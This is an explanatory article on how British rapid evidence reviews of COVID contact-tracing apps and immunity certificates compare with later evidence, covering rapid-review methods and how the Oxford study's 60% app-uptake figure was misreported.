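# How Well Rapid Evidence Reviews of COVID Technologies Held Up, and What That Means for Fast Advice on AI

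## The technologies and the reviews written about them

A rapid review is a summary of evidence that researchers finish in days to months by shortening or skipping steps of a systematic review, a slower process in which they search for all studies on a question by a stated method and judge the quality of each. In 2020 and early 2021, several British expert groups wrote rapid reviews of technologies that governments hoped would get them out of COVID-19 lockdowns, mainly contact-tracing phone apps and certificates for people thought to be immune. The groups had no outcome evidence, meaning measurements of what a technology did after people had started using it. That evidence arrived over the next few years, making it possible to check the early claims.

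In the spring of 2020 governments had few tools against COVID. There was no vaccine, and the consensus was that one was more than a year away, according to *Exit through the App Store?* (2020), a review from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI. The UK had run fewer than 300,000 tests, mostly on the sickest patients and on key workers. Health officials had stopped tracing contacts once the virus was spreading across the whole country, which some experts put down to a shortage of tests and tracers. *Test, Trace, Isolate* (2020), from DELVE, a group the Royal Society convened to analyse pandemic data, estimated that there were 10,000 to 20,000 new infections a day in early May. Lockdown was also doing damage through domestic abuse, mental illness and a looming recession. Ministers wanted a way to let people move again without a surge in cases.

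### Tracing contacts by hand and by phone

Contact tracing is an old public health method. A tracer asks an infected patient who was close to them while they were infectious, finds those people and tells them to isolate or quarantine. Tracing aims to lower the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. At an R of 2, ten cases lead to twenty and then forty, whereas at 0.8 they lead to eight and then about six, so the epidemic shrinks. Tracing doesn't have to catch every infection to be useful, because it works alongside other measures that lower R. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, called it one of the few tools available apart from social distancing, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to government launch of the NHS Test and Trace service*.

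COVID-19 is hard to trace because it spreads fast and people pass it on before they feel ill. DELVE estimated that five to six days pass between a case and the moment when the people they infected become infectious. If testing and tracing together take five days, tracers reach those people barely in time or too late. Interviews also miss some contacts because, as the epidemiologists Marcel Salathé and Ciro Cattuto pointed out in a passage quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, people can't name a stranger who sat beside them on a train.

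Digital contact tracing uses data from phones or other sources to find people who were near an infected person. In the version most European governments considered, each phone sends out random codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and logs the codes it receives from phones nearby. Software scores each encounter, for instance by how close the phones were and for how long. If a user turns out to be infected, people whose encounters with that user scored high enough get a warning. Some countries used existing records instead of an app. South Korea combined phone location, credit card data and CCTV footage, and according to DELVE could reconstruct an infected person's movements in ten minutes.

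App designers had to decide where the matching should happen. In a centralised design, the records of contacts go to a server, where the health authority stores and analyses them. That can help officials spot outbreaks, but it also gives the state a record of who met whom. In a decentralised design, the log stays on the phone. When a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the app uploads a set of random codes, which other users' phones regularly download and check against their own logs. In this form of digital contact tracing, called exposure notification, the phone itself works out whether its owner was exposed and warns them if so.

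Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, backed exposure notification. Apple (2020) announced the partnership on 10 April. According to Privacy International's *Apple and Google partner to create interoperable platform for contact tracing*, the phones' anonymous codes would change every 15 minutes and nobody would keep a central list of matched phones. The following month, the companies released software that public health agencies could build into their own apps, as described in Google's *Exposure Notification API launches to support public health agencies*. Users had to opt in, the system collected no location data, and people who fell ill could decide whether to report it.

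The companies also strongly influenced the choice of design. Singapore's TraceTogether app, which matched contacts on a central server, worked on an iPhone only if the owner kept the phone unlocked with the app open on the screen. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that Apple planned to lift this restriction from early May 2020, but only for apps that matched contacts on the phone. A government could still build an app that kept central records, but it would work badly on a large share of its citizens' phones.

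### Certificates

An immunity certificate is a document or code showing that its holder has recovered from infection and is presumed immune. In April 2020 the idea was to let holders go back to work, care for the sick and move about while everyone else stayed at home. This depended on an antibody test, which checks blood for signs of past infection, and the assumption that a positive result meant protection for a known length of time.

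Once vaccines were available, the proposal became a COVID certificate, which many people called a vaccine passport and which could rest on vaccination, recovery or a negative test. The Council of the EU's *EU digital COVID certificate* sets out the European rules, under which proof of a first course of vaccination lasted 270 days and proof of recovery 180. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What place should COVID-19 vaccine passports have in society?* (2021) described a vaccine passport as a combination of health information, a check on the holder's identity, and a rule about what the holder may do. Most of the arguments were about that rule.

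### The review of April 2020

*Exit through the App Store?* appeared on 20 April 2020. More than twenty experts contributed, from fields including clinical medicine, data protection, philosophy and anthropology. Northumbria University's *Membership of expert group providing input into Ada Lovelace Institute report* dates the group's work from 7 to 20 April. In those two weeks, Apple and Google announced their system and the UK government confirmed that it was building an app. Because time was short, the review concentrated on England and left a full ethical analysis for later.

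They covered symptom-tracking apps, in which people report how they feel so that researchers can follow the disease, as well as contact-tracing apps and immunity certificates. For each they asked whether the technology was feasible and effective, and whether it would add anything to the response. They had very little to go on. They knew of no public study, from any country, of how well digital contact tracing worked. (Cochrane, the network known for systematic reviews of medical evidence, published its own rapid review of the subject later that year.)

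The Ada Lovelace Institute found "insufficient evidence" to support contact-tracing apps as an effective technology against the pandemic. In the executive summary, it went further and concluded that, on the evidence then available, the apps' technical limitations and "deep social risks" outweighed their value. The first claim describes the state of research in April 2020 and seems hard to dispute. The second depends on an estimate of how much good an app would do, which had to come from expert judgement because there were no studies to draw on.

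The wording also differed between documents. The review's opening page describes "an absence of evidence" to support immediate national deployment, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's news notice from the same day, *Should the UK Government use technology to transition from the COVID-19 public* (2020), uses "no evidence". A hurried reader could take either phrase to mean that researchers had tested the apps and found them useless, when nobody had tested them yet. The press picked up the bolder claim, and the Health Service Journal's headline was about the risk outweighing the value.

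The Institute did not reject the apps for good. It proposed an expert gatekeeper, a Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies (GATE), to stand beside the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and decide when an app was ready. GATE would take four things into account:

- evidence that manual contact tracing needed digital support;
- widespread testing for the general population;
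- the app's potential for "wide and consistent use" by more than 60% of the population, a figure that goes back to a model by Oxford University researchers;
- a full understanding of how the app stored and moved data.

The Institute argued that even an approved app would work only as a supplement to human tracers and only if it relied on confirmed tests. It wanted the government to delay an app until there was enough testing and manual tracing to meet the extra demand and to cover people without smartphones. It also saw no basis for making an app compulsory.

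The review found "no credible basis" for a comprehensive regime of immunity certificates at that time. No country had an accurate enough antibody test in wide use, and nobody knew how long immunity lasted or whether it varied between groups. The virus was so new that finding out whether protection could last a year was expected to take nine more months. The review advised the government to work out a strategy on immunity first and leave digital certificates until later. It also warned that making immunity part of a person's identity could lead to discrimination and stigma.

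The Institute wanted new primary legislation, meaning Acts that Parliament debates and passes, for all three technologies. For the apps, the law would set out what the data could be used for and who could see it, and would require its deletion after a set period. The main worry was scope creep, the use of data or a system beyond its original purpose. The proposed safeguards would therefore have made it unlawful to use app data in immigration cases, in court or in decisions about welfare benefits, and would have stopped employers from sacking people because of it. A second body would scrutinise government decisions as ministers made them, a role modelled on that of the lawyer John Scott QC, whom Police Scotland had just appointed to examine its emergency powers.

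The review warned that any "final" conclusion "would likely be outdated within days" and described itself as an attempt to open up a public debate. Politicians and officials used it anyway because they needed some evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's page about the review lists an MP who took it to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and a peer who drew on it for a question in the Lords. According to an unofficial, anonymous Whitehall source cited on the page, it also appeared in ministers' briefing notes. Two weeks after publication, the Institute issued a follow-up paper on the milestones an app should meet before roll-out, which the lawyers' society SCL reported in *Ada Lovelace Institute warns on possible loss of public trust* (2020).

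### Four more reviews

DELVE, short for Data Evaluation and Learning for Viral Epidemics, asked how the UK should run testing, tracing and isolation as a whole. SAGE discussed an early version of DELVE's report on 19 May 2020, and DELVE published the report on 27 May, the day before the government launched NHS Test and Trace. In DELVE's model, tracing contacts outside the household prevented 5 to 15% of new infections. The group expected phone apps to supplement manual tracing.

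The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, published a briefing on 18 June 2020 that drew on an online meeting of experts held in April. *COVID-19 antibody testing and ‘immunity certification’* (2020) concluded that antibody tests could not justify freeing some people from general restrictions. The science was too uncertain, too many ethical concerns were unresolved, and so few people had caught the virus that the scheme was impractical in any case. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already come out against immunity passports. The briefing also cited *Exit through the App Store?* in its discussion of the technology, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

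By February 2021 vaccination was under way and attention had turned to vaccine passports. According to Nuffield College's *Vaccine passports* (2021), Melinda Mills and Christopher Dye wrote the Royal Society's *Twelve criteria for the development and use of COVID-19 vaccine passports* (2021), which is dated 14 February. Their criteria ranged from benchmarks for immunity to data security, cost, law and ethics. They concluded that a passport system was feasible but that not all the criteria had yet been met.

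Three days later the Ada Lovelace Institute published the findings of 17 experts who had spent two weeks discussing how governments should act on vaccine passports, with Sir Jonathan Montgomery as chair. They concluded that a roll-out was "not currently justified", because a person's vaccination status did not yet give clear evidence of their risk to others. But they also thought a general ban was neither desirable nor achievable, and wanted the government to write rules at once. The institute's longer report, *Checkpoints for vaccine passports* (2021), followed in May and set out requirements for governments and developers.

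In February, both groups saw that science had not settled how far vaccination stops people from passing the virus on. Their verdicts sound opposed, and newspaper readers may well have taken them that way, but Mills and Dye were mostly judging whether anyone could build a workable passport, while Montgomery's group was judging whether a government should introduce one that month.

### What governments did

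- **May 2020.** The government tried out a first NHS contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, as it announced in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus test, track and trace plan launched on Isle of Wight*. This app would have stored users' data centrally.
- **18 June 2020.** The government abandoned that design because the app did not detect contacts reliably on some phones, and turned to the Apple and Google system. The official statement bore the cheerful title *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*. ITV News' *Timeline* (2020) has a health minister telling MPs just the day before that the app might not be ready until winter.
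- **August 2020.** Residents of the Isle of Wight and the London borough of Newham, along with NHS volunteers, began testing a second app, Lintern (2020) reported in the Independent. It used the Apple and Google software and did not share people's data with the government.
- **24 September 2020.** The second app launched in England and Wales, as set out in the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS COVID-19 app launches across England and Wales* (2020). Anyone aged 16 or over could use it.
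- **2021.** Certificates spread. By February, Israel and Poland were already using them to relax restrictions for holders, according to the Royal Society. The EU's version took effect on 1 July 2021 and expired on 30 June 2023, by the dates in the European Commission's *EU Digital COVID Certificate*. England put its COVID pass in a separate NHS app, away from the contact-tracing one.
- **27 April 2023.** The NHS COVID-19 app closed, and it left the app stores on 16 May, as *NHS COVID-19 app statistics* records. The UK Health Security Agency's *COVID-19 testing approach from April 2023* gives the official reason: with vaccines, treatments and high immunity in the population, the government no longer needed it.

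## How a rapid review is made and how it can be scored later

Systematic reviews listed on PROSPERO, a public register, take 67 weeks on average from registration to publication (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019, *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*). At that pace, a team that registered a review on 20 April 2020, the day the Ada Lovelace Institute published its own, would have published around August 2021, about ten months after the NHS app launched in England and Wales. To finish in time, reviewers have to leave something out, and readers need to know what they omitted.

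Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024) set a six-month limit for Cochrane's own rapid reviews in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews*. In their view, a review that keeps every step is still a systematic review, even if the team finished it sooner by working longer hours. A team that cuts steps should tell readers which ones.

### The steps, and what reviewers cut

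Cochrane's rapid review of digital contact tracing is a good example because it reports its method in detail. Anglemyer and nine co-authors searched for studies up to 5 May 2020 and published the review in August. Cochrane's *Are digital contact tracing technologies effective during infectious disease outbreaks?* describes the steps in between.

Any review begins with a question narrow enough to answer. Reviewers choose the people, intervention, comparison and outcomes to study, and write these into a protocol before they see the results so that they can't change the criteria to suit the studies. Rapid reviewers usually ask a smaller question. Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit (2026), in *Rapid Reviews*, advise them to pick no more than seven main outcomes, including at least one harm. A smaller question rarely makes the answer wrong, but it may not tell a minister what they needed to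 know. The Cochrane team narrowed its question little. It looked at how many contacts and new cases the tools found, how long tracing took, privacy and access, and it accepted studies of any outbreak disease and almost any design.

The next step is the search. In a full review, an information specialist, usually a librarian, searches many databases, and the team also checks trial registers, reference lists and grey literature, meaning reports that never appeared in a journal. Rapid reviewers look in fewer places and so may miss studies, though how much this matters depends on which shortcuts they take. In 2023 Haby, Barreto and colleagues brought together 87 studies and reviews of such shortcuts in *What are the best methods for rapid reviews of the research evidence?* They concluded that searching a single database or leaving out older papers raises the risk of bias, but that searching two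 databases plus reference lists comes close to a full search. Cochrane searched three databases and its own register of COVID studies. It went back only to 2000, which matters little for phone apps, and set no language limit, according to Evidence Aid's *Digital contact tracing technologies in epidemics (search done on 5 May 2020)* (2020).

For a new technology, a search's end date matters more than its start date. Cochrane's search was three months old when the review came out. Evidence Aid, a charity that summarises research for emergencies, counted three relevant studies still under way and one article the review team had yet to assess. Living reviews are updated continually to solve this problem.

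A search can return thousands of titles. In a full review, two people independently screen the titles and abstracts, then the whole papers. In a rapid review, both people screen a sample, often a fifth, and if they agree well enough, one of them screens the rest alone. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, and as many as 58%. Cochrane kept two screeners throughout.

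The team saved time on data extraction and quality assessment by having one reviewer do the work and another check it. In a full review, two people would extract the data separately and compare. Haby and colleagues found that using one reviewer and a checker produces slightly more errors but similar overall results, though only one study has tested it. The risk of error clearly grows when nobody checks. Garritty and colleagues discourage teams from skipping the quality assessment, since a review without one gives careful and sloppy trials the same weight.

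When studies are similar, reviewers can pool them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results. Teams short of time, or with studies too different to combine, describe the results in words instead. Reviewers then rate the certainty of each finding, usually with GRADE, a scheme with four levels (high, moderate, low and very low). They lower the rating for faults such as small numbers or biased designs. A rapid review may grade only the most important outcomes. Skipping the grades altogether seems the worst shortcut for a minister, who then has no indication of how certain each finding is.

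### What Cochrane found

The review included twelve studies, none of which had measured a COVID app in use. Six were cohort studies, which follow groups of real people. Three of these came from outbreaks of Ebola in Sierra Leone, tuberculosis in Botswana and whooping cough in the United States, and three from schools where researchers had imitated an outbreak. The other six were modelling studies, four of which modelled COVID.

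The Ebola study shows how far the evidence was from the question. Over four months in 2015, tracers used an app for 18 cases and paper forms for 25, as Jaca, Iwu and Wiysonge (2020) explain in *Cochrane corner*. The tracers found twice as many close contacts per case with the app. But this app was a digital form for health workers, so it did not detect contacts itself and the public did not have to install it. In the American hospital, radio tags picked up 45 close contacts where a search of medical records found 13. Cochrane rated the certainty of these results as very low, partly because nobody knew the true number of contacts, so a longer list may not mean better tracing.

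The models were more directly relevant. In one, digital tracing reduced R by 18% and manual tracing by 35%, both compared with self-isolation alone. In the other, the reductions were 26% and 53%. If self-isolation alone held R at 1.3, digital tracing would lower it to about 1.07 in the first model, so the epidemic would keep growing, and to 0.96 in the second, so it would slowly shrink. Manual tracing would lower it to 0.85 or 0.61. These estimates assumed that 53% of the population would have the app and that human tracers would reach 95 to 100% of contacts. The figure for human tracers seems optimistic.

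Cochrane graded the modelling evidence as low certainty. The abstract of *Digital contact tracing technologies in epidemics* that the journal accepted on 5 August still gave the grade as moderate, with the same two models, percentages and reservations. In the published summary for lay readers, digital tracing "probably" reduces infections, a word Cochrane normally reserves for moderate certainty. Grading therefore involves a good deal of judgement, and a reader in a hurry could easily have picked up the stronger wording.

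The overall conclusion was that the technology was "largely unproven" in real outbreaks. A slower review would probably not have got much further, because there was very little evidence to find. *Automated and partly automated contact tracing*, a full systematic review of a closely related question from the same month, started with 4,036 records and ended with 15, seven of which had not been peer-reviewed. It couldn't pool the results either.

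### A panel instead of a search

The Ada Lovelace Institute also called its April paper a rapid evidence review, but it relied on its panel of experts. Unlike a review of published studies, a panel can discuss things nobody has studied yet. A lawyer, for example, can work out how an employer might misuse an app before any employer has done it. Cochrane found no evidence on whether people would accept the technology, so it could not report on acceptance.

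The drawback of a panel is that nobody can rerun it. Twenty different experts might have reached a different view of the apps, and readers can't tell whether they would have. Another team could repeat Cochrane's search with the same databases, dates and criteria and see what the first team had missed. Cochrane also rated its findings on a fixed scale. The Institute gave no such rating to its conclusion that the risks outweighed the apps' value, although that claim was much more consequential.

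The panel's method did not make its assessment of the research any worse, since the Institute's "insufficient evidence" in April and Cochrane's "largely unproven" in August are effectively the same conclusion. But the Institute wanted the government to hold off, while Cochrane asked for better studies and told governments to protect disadvantaged groups and take privacy seriously.

### How often rapid and full reviews disagree

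Marshall and colleagues took the main result from each of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, covering 16,088 studies, and recalculated it without the studies that a given shortcut would have missed. They then measured how far the pooled odds ratio moved. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an event, such as death, between people who had a treatment and people who didn't.) Searching only PubMed, a free database of medical papers, changed the results least: 81% moved by less than 5%, and about 10% either moved by 20% or more or lost all their data. Searching only the last five years left 48% of the reviews with no studies. Using only the largest trial shifted the result by 30% or more in a third of cases. None of the shortcuts pushed results consistently in one direction.

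Whether that is good enough depends on the user. The same paper cites a survey of 556 guideline writers and policymakers, in which the median respondent would tolerate a 10% risk of a wrong answer. A PubMed-only search is at about that limit, and a 20% shift in an odds ratio often won't make a right answer wrong. But the simulation assumed that reviewers would find every relevant paper in PubMed, which real reviewers don't do.

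Taylor‐Phillips, Geppert and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of a full systematic review versus rapid review approaches*, reviewed the accuracy of a newborn screening test for a rare inherited disease twice, once quickly and once in full. Ten papers were relevant. One reviewer working alone would have missed one of them and the other would have missed four, and both approaches without a checker let through important mistakes in the data. When a second person checked a fifth of the work, the quick review found all ten papers, and the team read 2,176 fewer titles and abstracts than for the full review.

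Affengruber and colleagues ran nine rapid reviews, shortening both the search and the screening, on three topics that Cochrane teams were already reviewing in full. They then asked the Cochrane authors whether they would have reached the same conclusions from the smaller sets of studies. The Cochrane authors would have done so in seven cases, including all six reviews of cancer treatments, although they would have been less certain about one of the two cancers. The other two cases were both on the public health topic, which was giving cash to poor people without conditions. The rapid reviews on that topic found only 38 to 48% of the 21 relevant studies, largely because many were grey literature or in journals that PubMed doesn't cover.

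Both failures left too little information to reach a conclusion, rather than leading to the opposite one. This matters for contact-tracing apps, another public health topic where much of the early work had not been peer reviewed. A thin search on such a topic can end in "insufficient evidence" even when evidence exists.

Other researchers have compared pairs of real reviews by different groups. According to *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*, a quick assessment by the Scottish medicines body matched a longer one by NICE, its counterpart in England, on whether to accept a treatment in 20 of 21 pairs. Marshall and colleagues mention 16 more pairs, two of which had important differences. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* includes a set of six pairs in which one conclusion changed. It also describes a rapid review that concluded potato peel was effective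 for burns, while a systematic review by another group, with searches covering the same dates, concluded that it wasn't.

Newer comparisons are small. In *Systematic Versus Rapid Review* (2023), Smela, Toumi and colleagues searched one database for studies on feeding patients on ventilators. They found the same ten studies as Cochrane and screened titles 16 times faster, but they tested only one topic, and some of the researchers work for companies. In software engineering, *Comparing the efficacy of rapid review with a systematic review* (2025) describes a rapid and a full review that each found 30 pieces of evidence, though the two sets were not identical.

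It is often hard to find out what rapid reviewers did. *Quality of conduct and reporting in rapid reviews*, a pre-pandemic audit of 66 reviews, found that they met a median of 4 out of 11 items on a standard quality checklist. Only 9% listed the studies they had included and excluded. COVID brought many more rapid reviews. Garritty and colleagues report a check of 128 reviews, 17 of them Cochrane's, against the guidance Cochrane had issued in 2020. Many teams had not asked a colleague to review their search strategy, and lack of time was a common reason given for departing from the guidance. Others did more than it required and kept two screeners. In *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders*, the Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre reported that a single reviewer usually chose the studies and extracted the data for its own reviews, sometimes with a check on a sample.

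Low scores on such audits don't always mean bad work. *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic*, an overview of early COVID reviews, notes that some of the reviews it rated were published as letters or short communications with no room for methods.

Across the sets of paired reviews, rapid and full reviews agreed roughly 80 to 95% of the time. That is reassuring for topics that have been studied, like the drugs that dominate these comparisons. The British groups had hardly any studies of apps to find, so a comparison of search methods can't show how good their judgement was.

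### Five kinds of claim and four results

A review's claims need separate marks because some can turn out right while others turn out wrong. *Exit through the App Store?*, for example, contains findings about research, warnings about employers and proposals for new laws. The claims in the British reviews fall into five kinds, and each kind needs different evidence to settle it.

| Kind of claim | Example from 2020 | What settles it |
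|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | Ada Lovelace Institute: there is insufficient evidence to support contact-tracing apps | The studies that existed on that date |
| Mechanism | Salathé and Cattuto: patients can't name the stranger who sat beside them on a train, so interviews miss contacts | Measurements of that step in real use |
| Number | DELVE: tracing contacts outside the household prevents 5 to 15% of new infections | Measured figures for the same quantity |
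| Prediction of harm | Ada Lovelace Institute: making immunity part of a person's identity could lead to discrimination | Records of harm in places that used the technology |
| Recommendation | Ada Lovelace Institute: delay an app until there is enough testing and manual tracing | What happened where governments took such advice and where they didn't |

A claim **held** if later evidence supports it as the reviewers worded it. It **held in part** if, for example, the direction was right but the size was wrong, or it was true in some countries but not others. It **failed** if the evidence contradicts it. It was **never tested** if nobody measured the thing in question or the situation it described never came about.

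The claim in the table's top row held up. Cochrane's search extended two weeks past the Institute's publication date and still found no study of a COVID app in use. What researchers learned about apps in 2021 doesn't affect that score, but it matters a great deal for the Institute's other claim, that the risks outweighed the apps' value.

Recommendations are harder to score because advice is neither true nor false. One can only check the facts behind the advice and compare places that followed it with places that didn't, and those places usually differed in other ways too. Loosely worded warnings are also difficult to score, because they are almost never wrong. A warning that a technology "could lead to discrimination" comes true if one employer uses it to discriminate against one applicant. It is more useful to check whether the harm was common or serious enough that it should have changed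 the decision.

### Three ways to get the score wrong

Readers can mistake absence of evidence for evidence of no effect, and Cochrane's "largely unproven" invites that mistake as much as the Institute's "no evidence" did. Somebody reading it in August 2020 could have taken it as a verdict against the NHS app, which was about to launch. Michael Hopkins, who studies innovation at the University of Sussex, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane rapid review of digital contact tracing technologies* why the missing evidence would be hard to get. Apps built on the Apple and Google system don't report data centrally, so it is difficult to know when they have warned someone at risk. This protected users' privacy, but it also meant that an app that worked well could have looked unproven for a long time.

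Hindsight can cause a different sort of error. In April 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported a consensus that a vaccine was more than a year away. Britain started vaccinating on 8 December, less than eight months later. The forecast was wrong, but the Institute had accurately reported what experts believed, and it was sensible to plan around that belief because earlier vaccines had taken years to develop. Criticising the reviewers for not telling ministers to wait for a vaccine relies on something nobody knew in April. Scoring with hindsight can also give too much credit to a reviewer who made a lucky guess for bad reasons.

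A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it or because plans changed for another reason. Critics of centralised apps feared that officials would use the contact records for other purposes. The government dropped its centralised app in June 2020, so England never had such records to misuse. This doesn't show that the warning was a false alarm, or that the critics prevented the harm, since the official reason for the change was technical. Evidence on whether the warning was right has to come from countries whose apps did keep central records, such as Singapore.

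## The claim that 60% of people had to use the app

The best-known number in the argument over contact-tracing apps was 60%, the share of the population that supposedly had to use one before it would work. It was one of four things the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted GATE, its proposed gatekeeper, to consider. The Oxford University team behind the number had estimated the share needed for an app to stop the epidemic while most of life went back to normal, which is a narrower claim.

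### The Oxford simulation

*Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020) was a report to NHSX, the health service technology unit that was developing the app. It simulated a city of a million people whose ages and households matched British data. Every day these people met their families, a regular group at work or school, and random strangers in places such as public transport. With no measures in place, each infected person passed the virus to 3 to 3.4 others. The app began tracing contacts at the end of a 35-day lockdown.

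When a user reported symptoms, the app warned the people that user had met over the past seven days. It didn't wait for a test, because in the simulation even a 24-hour wait for the result led to more cases and deaths. The other main assumptions were:

- Everyone who got a warning isolated for 14 days, except that 2% gave up each day, so about three-quarters lasted the full period.
- The app registered 80% of contacts.
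- Of the people with symptoms, 80% isolated together with their households, whether or not they had the app.
- People over 70 went on staying at home.
- Everyone else mixed as they had before the pandemic.

Assuming that everybody would obey a warning made the app look more effective, while assuming a full return to normal mixing made it look less effective. Hinch and colleagues acknowledged that people might well keep some distance after a lockdown.

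They then varied the share of smartphone owners with the app from 0% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. The app suppressed the epidemic once 80% of smartphone owners used it, which was 56% of the population, since about 70% of people had a smartphone. At that level of use, warning direct contacts alone was enough only if the epidemic grew fairly slowly. To control faster-growing epidemics, the app had to send the contacts' households into quarantine too, which kept about half as many people at home as a lockdown would.

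The app still helped when fewer than 56% of people used it. Deaths over 140 days fell in a roughly straight line as use rose, and even low use delayed the next lockdown. The University of Oxford's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020), the press release for the study, gave the requirement as "approximately 60%", "around half" and 56% in different places. It estimated that the app would prevent one infection for every one or two users, and added that the requirement might be lower if people kept up some social distancing.

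### How a result became a requirement

The Ada Lovelace Institute's review came out four days later. Its chapter on contact tracing reported the study fairly, saying that about 60% uptake could suppress the epidemic, that the model assumed full compliance with warnings, and that lower use could still help. But the recommendations kept only the figure, changed it from about 60% to "more than 60%", and made it a condition for launching an app at all.

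The figure also didn't fit the app the Institute wanted, which would rely on confirmed tests. The Oxford team had calculated 56% for an app that acted on symptoms, and one that waited for tests would presumably have needed more users. The Institute also made a small error in equating 60% of the population with 80% of smartphone owners, since the Oxford figures imply about 86%.

GATE only had to take the 60% figure into account, and it had to judge potential uptake, which nobody could know in advance. The Institute cited a survey in which 74% of 1,055 British adults said they would definitely or probably install the app, which would have been enough to pass. The app would have failed on the evidence from Singapore, where about 13% of people were using TraceTogether and the authorities thought they needed 75%.

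Two weeks later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Provisos for a Contact Tracing App* (2020) stated more firmly that suppressing the epidemic depended on 80% of smartphone users downloading the app and following its instructions. Most later versions of the claim dropped the link to suppression. *Provisos* also raised a better argument for a minimum, which was that an app with very few users might do harm by giving them misplaced confidence. Nobody had an estimate of how few that would be.

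Government advisers also turned the model into a list of requirements. Ackland and Ackland (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, reviewed the Oxford work and concluded that a successful app needed 75% take-up, detection of at least 85% of the contacts that led to infection, and 80% of warned people quarantining before they had symptoms. They thought the model's compliance assumptions were optimistic, and pointed out that an app used by 75% of Android users would be more popular than Facebook.

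According to The Herald, Christophe Fraser, the senior researcher on the Oxford team, told the BBC that about 60% of people would have to use the app "for this intervention alone" to stop a resurgence, and that the number might be a bit smaller with distancing, testing and manual tracing. The figure spread more widely without these qualifications, and Merrick (2020), *NHS contact tracing app needs 60% take-up to be successful, expert warns*, had it in the headline. Some journalists gave a fuller account. BBC Science Focus' *contact tracing app could stop spread if 80 per cent use it* reported both the 60% figure and the benefit from lower use.

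By 4 May 2020, the 60% claim was already being corrected. *NHS tracing app will prove useful even if only one in five* (Horti, 2020) reported that Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, thought 20% uptake would provide useful insights and 40% would make a "big difference". That summer an Oxford spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review that the app began to protect people at "much lower levels" than 60%. Linux Foundation Public Health (2020), which helped health agencies launch apps, passed this on to its clients because so many were asking about the threshold. It also cited a newer Oxford model of Washington State, in which an app with 15% uptake cut infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%.

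Quartz then explained that people had misunderstood the 60% figure, but the same article referred to "the 15% threshold" and counted the countries that had reached it. The Oxford team had given 15% only as an example of low uptake that still did some good.

Researchers also kept using the old number. In Germany, *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* predicted that the national app would miss a "56% target mark", with 34.7% adoption among people aged 18 to 77. *Data Quality and Network Considerations for Mobile Contact Tracing and Health Monitoring* advises developers in a heading to ensure at least 56% adoption. As late as 2022, *Data Management and Privacy Policy of COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps* repeated the claim that an app is considered effective when at least 60% of people use it, citing an earlier paper by the Oxford group.

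Some corrections went too far. AlgorithmWatch's 2021 evidence review, *Digital contact tracing apps*, states that the study by Hinch and colleagues never claimed a 60% threshold. Hinch and colleagues did find a threshold of 56%, but it was for suppressing the epidemic under their assumptions.

### Why coverage has no threshold

An app can register a contact between two people only if both of them use it. If uptake is *u* and users are spread at random, each person has the app with probability *u*, so the app covers *u* × *u* of contacts. At 28% uptake, that is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8%.

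Phones also miss some of the contacts they should register. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) analysed 26 million contacts between users of Norway's first app and estimated that it detected 80% of them. The last column of the table applies that rate.

| Uptake | Contacts where both people have the app | Contacts the app detects, at 80% |
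|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 2% |
| 28% | 8% | 6% |
| 40% | 16% | 13% |
| 56% | 31% | 25% |
| 60% | 36% | 29% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% |

An app can record a contact only if both people use it, so even at 60% uptake it would miss about two-thirds of contacts, and halving the number of users would cut coverage to a quarter. The sceptics were right about this. But coverage rises smoothly with uptake, with no threshold at 60%. Going from 28% to 29% uptake adds about 0.6 percentage points of coverage, and going from 59% to 60% adds about 1.2.

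People who install an app, though, tend to have friends, relatives and colleagues who have it too. If 28% of people use the app and a user's contacts are twice as likely as average to be users, coverage is 0.28 × 0.56, or about 16%, double the figure for random mixing. *Flipping the Perspective in Contact Tracing* (2020), by the developers of a campus app at Georgia Tech, makes a similar point. It calculates that in a dense place like a university, users begin to link up into a large network once adoption passes roughly 3 divided by the number of contacts a typical person has in two weeks, which is 5% for 60 contacts. This is a threshold for connecting users to one another, however, and an app could pass it without stopping an outbreak.

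When app users cluster, other groups have hardly any protection. *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (2021) reports simulations, some on the real contact network of a primary school, in which clustering helped when few people had the app, but an even spread worked better when most people had it because users then shielded everybody else. *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) describes a similar pattern, in which outbreaks shrank as users clustered more, but only up to a point short of complete separation.

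There is a real threshold at higher uptake, where the app brings R, the reproduction number, below 1. That threshold depends on what else people are doing to reduce transmission. When Elmokashfi and colleagues put their detection rates into an epidemic model, the app needed 95% uptake if R started at 2.7, but only about 40% if distancing and other measures had already brought R down to 1.5. Both figures assume that people isolate within four hours.

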